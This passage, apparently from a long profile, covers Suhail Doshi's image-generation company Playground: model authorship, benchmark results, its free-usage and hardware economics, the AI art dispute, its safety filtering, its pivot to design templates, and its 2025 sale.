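Playground's requested citation for v2 lists Doshi as the last of six authors, but the team credits in its announcement, *Playground v2: A new leap in creativity*, name five researchers and four helpers without him. He is also the last of six authors on the v2.5 paper and the ninth of ten on the v3 paper. Daiqing Li is the first author on v2 and v2.5 and the last on v3, whose first author is Bingchen Liu. Chase Lambert, the former Mighty engineer, is also an author of v3.

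In machine learning, the first author has usually done the most work and the last often leads the group, but this is only a custom, and neither paper says who did what. Lightcone Podcast's *The Hunt for State of the Art (with Suhail Doshi)* (2024) says Doshi "created" the model. His co-authorship shows that he took part, but not that he designed the networks or ran the training. He told Latent Space, "I'm not trained as a researcher." In interviews, he showed that he knew the technical choices well and could explain why the company trained its own models, measured them against Midjourney and gave away early weights.

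### Later comparisons

Researchers outside Playground have since tested v2.5 against newer models. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX-Reason-6M & PRISM-Bench*, gave 19 models 700 prompts and had two AI models score the pictures out of 100 for looks and for how well they matched the prompt:

| Model | Scored by GPT-4.1 | Scored by Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 60.4 | 57.0 |
| Playground v2.5 | 64.1 | 57.1 |
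| Qwen-Image | 79.9 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 85.3 | 80.4 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 86.3 | 80.7 |

V2.5 has a small lead over SDXL with one judge and none with the other, which rated SDXL's looks higher. The AI judges' ratings may not match the preferences of Playground's users, so these results do not refute the user study, but they suggest that the 4.8 figure would not hold for other prompts and judges. V2.5 trails newer models by much more, especially in lettering, where GPT-4.1 scored it 23.9 and GPT-Image-1 74.5. Fang and colleagues consider tests based on object detection, such as GenEval, too easy to distinguish between the best models.

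V2.5 is also weak on world knowledge. *ToolArtist* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on WISE, a set of 1,000 prompts that require facts about culture, science, time and place. V2.5 scored 0.49, an early version of SDXL scored 0.43, and Google's Nano Banana scored 0.89. On a test of historical and regional detail from 244 countries and regions, v2.5 scored 11.8 and Nano Banana 29.7.

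## Playground as a business, its sale, and Doshi's role since

### The plan in early 2023

Doshi wanted his models to serve a product. In early 2023, when Playground was four or five months old, he described it to The Cognitive Revolution as "kind of a toy." People typed a prompt and got a picture. If they liked everything except one detail, they could only try again, which he compared to opening a loot box, a video game prize whose contents depend on luck. He wanted a tool that could add a necklace to a portrait without changing the rest. Photoshop experts could already do that, so he aimed at people with good taste but no training. In the longer term, he imagined one large model that could create, edit and understand pictures, and later video.

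Doshi planned to attract users with a decent free product and collect training data that no rival had, from what they did and how they rated their pictures. Researchers would use the data to build new models, which would make the product very good and attract more users. Doshi expected AI companies to run short of public data, perhaps by the end of 2023, so private data looked like one of the few advantages a small company could hold for several years.

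Playground let users rate pictures as good, neutral or bad, but did not press them to, because it already had more ratings than it could use well. Some users marked everything they made as something they loved. A year later, Playground used the ratings to pick the final training pictures for v2.5. But the ratings reflected the taste of hobbyists, and in December 2023 a host of Latent Space suggested to Doshi that businesses would want a narrower range of pictures, so he might be optimizing for something he would not need later. "Yeah, possibly," Doshi said. He had pursued a toy almost on purpose, because he thought founders who scrutinize an idea too hard at the start can miss its most ambitious form.

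Oddly for the founder of an analytics company, Doshi ran no A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. He said that small changes need too much data. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the current rate, such as the share of visitors who sign up, and *d* is the change to detect. If 10% of visitors sign up, detecting a rise of five percentage points takes about 580 people in each group, and detecting a rise of one point takes 14,400. Doshi looked at two dashboards with 16 measures each every day, but he decided what to build by talking to users.

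### A thousand free images a day

Playground gave everyone 1,000 free images a day, while other services, Doshi said, gave about 100 a month. He chose 1,000 because it had been the 90th percentile of daily use before there was a limit, and he put the average at 45 to 50. If "average" means the mean, the two figures cannot describe the same group of people, because a tenth of them making at least 1,000 images each would bring the mean to at least 100. Perhaps he meant a typical user.

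Doshi's argument against charging per image came from Mixpanel, which had charged by the data point. A customer who sent a billion data points did not learn ten times as much as one who sent 100 million. Similarly, someone might need 50 or 100 attempts to get one good picture, and he thought charging for each would be like Photoshop charging for every brush stroke. A company that charged per image would also earn less after improving its model, unless people made many more pictures. At 2 cents an image, a good picture costs the customer $1 if one in 50 is good, but 20 cents if a better model makes one in ten good.

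Playground's costs rose with every image. If the computing for one image cost a tenth of a cent, someone who made 50 a day would cost the company $1.50 a month, and someone who used the whole free allowance would cost $30. The paid plan doubled the limit, so its heaviest users could cost $60. A flat subscription can cover this only if plenty of light users pay too.

Demand also grew when Playground's engineers made a slow part of the system about twice as fast, shortly before the interview. The number of images doubled immediately and was still rising. Doshi was pleased but uneasy. Some users told the company that making pictures cured their anxiety, and more and more users were reaching the daily limit. He wondered whether he should encourage "this level of obsession" by raising the limit.

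To keep costs down, Doshi bought graphics processors instead of renting them. He already had Mighty's machines and suppliers, and in early 2023 he was about to order a couple of hundred more processors. Heavy free use kept the machines busy, which made buying more worthwhile. If a processor costs $15,000 to buy, $2 an hour to rent and 30 cents an hour to power and house, buying saves $1.70 an hour and recovers the purchase price after about 8,800 hours, or a year of constant use. If the processor is busy only half the time, that takes more than two years, by which time faster chips are on sale.

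Doshi told Latent Space that running finished models was not very different from running Mixpanel's thousands of servers. Training them was harder than he had expected. All the machines in a training cluster work on one job, so a single failure can crash it. He also found the software for managing such jobs immature.

### From Thursday to Monday

In January 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released the weights of InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits pictures according to written instructions. They had trained it on artificial examples, using GPT-3 to write the instructions and Stable Diffusion to make the pictures before and after each change. The model could do roughly what Doshi wanted for Playground, and his team had read the paper and was preparing to train its own version. When the weights came out on a Thursday, the team put its other work aside, worked through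 Sunday and launched an editing feature based on them at 2 p.m. on Monday.

Playground got the feature months early and saved the cost of training. But any competitor could have done the same that weekend, and the release made Playground's own plans for such a model largely pointless. Doshi said a company could spend months on a model "and then someone just drops the weights." His answer was to work on valuable areas that others were probably neglecting, and to switch quickly when he guessed wrong.

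He was less worried about this in the long run. He had once expected all large models to become commodities, but after trying to do research himself, he thought people underestimated how hard it was. He thought older models might become commodities every two years or so while customers kept paying for the best one, so Playground would need to keep its model the best or close to it.

Doshi let many of Mighty's staff go when he changed direction, because the new company needed researchers more than browser engineers. In December 2022 he asked Sam Altman how to run a research team, and Altman told him research takes ten times as long as building a web app. A year later, Latent Space reported that Playground had raised $40 million. Doshi estimated that a company like OpenAI could afford to run ten experiments at once, at $50 million to $100 million each. He hoped to spend less by starting with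 a product and working back to a model.

### The dispute over AI art

In October 2022, Doshi wrote on Twitter that he believed AI art is art, and added some pictures he had made. For a week, people on Twitter and Reddit attacked him for it, some with death threats.

Artists had serious objections to Stable Diffusion. It was trained on pictures collected from the web, many of them by living artists who had neither agreed to this nor been paid. Anyone could type "a tiger by Greg Rutkowski" and get an imitation of that painter's style in seconds. Artists therefore had to compete for jobs with images made using their own work and often their names. Many illustrators already earned very little, and clients who wanted something cheap and quick were the most likely to switch to a machine. Critics also doubted that a person who writes a prompt is the author of the result, since someone who describes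 a picture to a painter has only commissioned it. In January 2023, three artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt over the use of their work.

Doshi was defensive at first, but then he talked to some of his critics and concluded that most felt threatened because they could barely make money from work they loved, and now software seemed to make it obsolete. He thought programmers tended to miss this because they enjoy automating things. He suggested to one critic that people who can draw might get more out of the new tools than anyone else, though he accepted that some would never enjoy using them.

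On authorship, he pointed to Playground's best users, who had begun signing their pictures. Others could not work out how to reproduce them, which he took as a sign of skill. Drawing on his own experience of making music, he said drum machines let people build songs from short loops of sound without learning an instrument, which led to hip hop. Bands kept playing, he said, and people still go to concerts even though recordings sound better. He expected AI to produce new kinds of art in the same way.

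This is a good answer to the claim that pictures made with AI cannot be art, since some take hundreds of attempts and a trained eye. It is a much weaker answer to artists whose work was used to train the models. Hip hop is an awkward example here, because a US court ruled against unlicensed sampling in 1991, and record companies now routinely get permission and pay for samples. Playground also protected its own pictures in the license for v2.

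Doshi expected the copying of named artists to fade. He told Latent Space that people typed those names only because they knew no other way to get an interesting picture. He wanted to let them choose five or six reference images and have the model pick up the style. Users would then not need to name an artist in the prompt, but they could still choose reference images that were all by one painter.

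### Misuse

When Latent Space asked Doshi about unsafe pictures in December 2023, he first said he thought faked pictures, sound and video would be among the biggest risks of the coming US election year. He said people who had never heard of ChatGPT might see a video of President Biden and have no reason to doubt it.

Playground removed sexual images from its training data so that the safety filters on its site would have less to catch. Doshi did not think such images were always harmful in training, since they help a model learn anatomy. He worried about nudity combined with the ability to reproduce a particular person's face. Earlier in the same interview, he had said he wanted researchers to solve the problem of keeping a face the same from one picture to the next, because users cared about it so much. Users wanted this for ordinary portraits, but it would also make fake nudes of real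 people more convincing.

He said the company saw "terrible things" on the site every day and had just finished a concentrated push on safety. He found it hard to say where the limits should be. Museums are full of nudes, but school classes also used Playground, and a child could come across such a picture in the public feed. Filtering the training data mattered more because Playground had published v2's weights that week, so people could run the model on their own computers without the site's filters.

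Doshi's other comments on the risks of AI in the early 2023 interview were more speculative. He imagined children whose closest friends were AI characters that were always interested and never tired, and a religion whose followers could talk to their god and get answers. The friendships made him uncomfortable, but he thought such a religion might have good values.

### From canvas to templates

By the end of 2023, Playground had become an editor for enthusiasts. Users could lay out many pictures on one canvas, extend a picture past its edges, erase objects and redraw a chosen area. Playground used a faster kind of image model to show a rough preview before the full image, so people spent less time "pulling down the slot machine lever." Doshi said he offered as much control as possible, even if that meant losing mainstream users. He was also proud of the public feed, where people learned from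 each other's prompts.

On August 29, 2024, Doshi turned to mainstream users instead with the launch of "Playground for Design," for making T-shirts, logos, social media posts and memes with the new v3 model, according to Playground's list of changes, *What's new* (2026). Users started from a template and described the changes they wanted. Foley, in *Playground may be the simplest AI image generator yet*, thought it was aimed at people who might use Canva or Adobe Express, two popular design programs for beginners, and wondered how many more image generators the market could support.

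Doshi had already given most of the reasons. He considered long prompts a defect that better software should fix, and he had always expected to move from hobbyists to businesses. Logos and flyers have obvious uses, whereas many of the pictures his users made were for fun. V3 was also better suited to logos and flyers than v2.5 because it could follow detailed descriptions and handle lettering.

The users who had made Playground popular lost much of what they had come for. *Playground Community and Data*, an undated guide by a software engineer and user who signs as AK, opens with "Join the exiles" and explains how to save pictures, prompts and lists of followers before a cutoff on "the 17th." Users had to scroll through all their pictures so that they loaded, then save the web page. AK wrote that people who only wanted to make pictures could try Playground's newer system, but those who wanted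 a community needed another site. According to *Playground AI Shuts Down Quietly* (2025), a machine-written summary of community reports, users also complained that the company had gutted the canvas and added censorship.

These users had supplied the ratings in Doshi's loop. With the redesign, Playground gave up many of these users for customers who wanted something different, much as the Latent Space host had feared.

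Image models were also a problem for Playground. In April 2025, it added OpenAI's 4o image model for editing. OpenAI had told Doshi in 2022 that it would concentrate on language, but it now sold a model that did much of what he had set out to build. Playground added Seedream, from the Chinese company ByteDance, on September 17. Three days later it made Google's Nano Banana its default model, describing it as faster and better at following instructions.

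This was less than 13 months after the launch of v3, well short of the two years Doshi had thought a leading model might last. Large companies with closed models overtook him, though he had worried mainly about models with free public weights. Using the large companies' models also brought back limits on the number of images. Paying users got 150 images a month from the three outside models combined, and free users got three, presumably because Playground had to pay for each image.

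### The sale

Rumors that the company was closing began before the sale. *Playground AI Shuts Down Quietly* reports that in early August 2025 Playground dismissed the people who made its templates and stopped hiring, and that by the middle of the month it had no plans for a v4 model and too little money to continue. No reliable source confirms this. Playground's changelog has 12 entries between April 23 and July 30, none in August and two in September, both for models from other companies. This fits a slowdown, but one would also expect it from a small team that had decided to stop training models, and a company preparing for a sale might slow down too.

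On December 5, 2025, a new team announced that it had taken over Playground. Playground (2025) said the acquisition had closed about a month earlier, in early November, and that the service was not going away. It thanked five members of the previous team, including "Suhail," for help with the transition. The new owners described themselves only as entrepreneurs from a range of startups. They did not disclose their names or the price, so it is unclear whether investors got their $40 million back. Doshi had explained the end of Mighty in a public thread within about a week of deciding on it, but no similar account of Playground's sale is known.

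Playground is still running under its new owners. In February 2026 they added a more expensive plan with unlimited pictures from v3, the model Doshi's team trained. In May they introduced Smart Layers, which separates a picture into objects and text that users can move, change or delete individually. That is close to the control Doshi wanted in 2023. The app's store page lists the seller as AI Playground, Inc., but doesn't identify the company's owners.

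In the same listing, Playground claims more than 9 million users and over 1 billion designs, or about 111 per user. In early 2023, the average user made that many in less than three days. If the figures are comparable, most people who tried Playground did not use it for long. Doshi used to warn Mixpanel's customers about running totals like these.

### Doshi since then

In July 2025, a few months before the sale, Doshi drew wide attention by warning on X that an engineer named Soham Parekh was working for three or four startups at once. Doshi wrote that he had fired Parekh about a year earlier, in Parekh's first week. Other founders replied that they had hired Parekh too. Parekh confirmed on the technology show TBPN that he had held several jobs at once. He said he was not proud of it and had done it because he was in financial difficulty.

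Doshi's current role is unclear. An undated copy of Mixpanel's Y Combinator listing has "Now: Particle" beside his name, but the entry may be years old and does not identify Particle. A news app and a maker of connected devices both use that name, and the listing does not link him to either. No first-hand source from 2026 confirms a current role.
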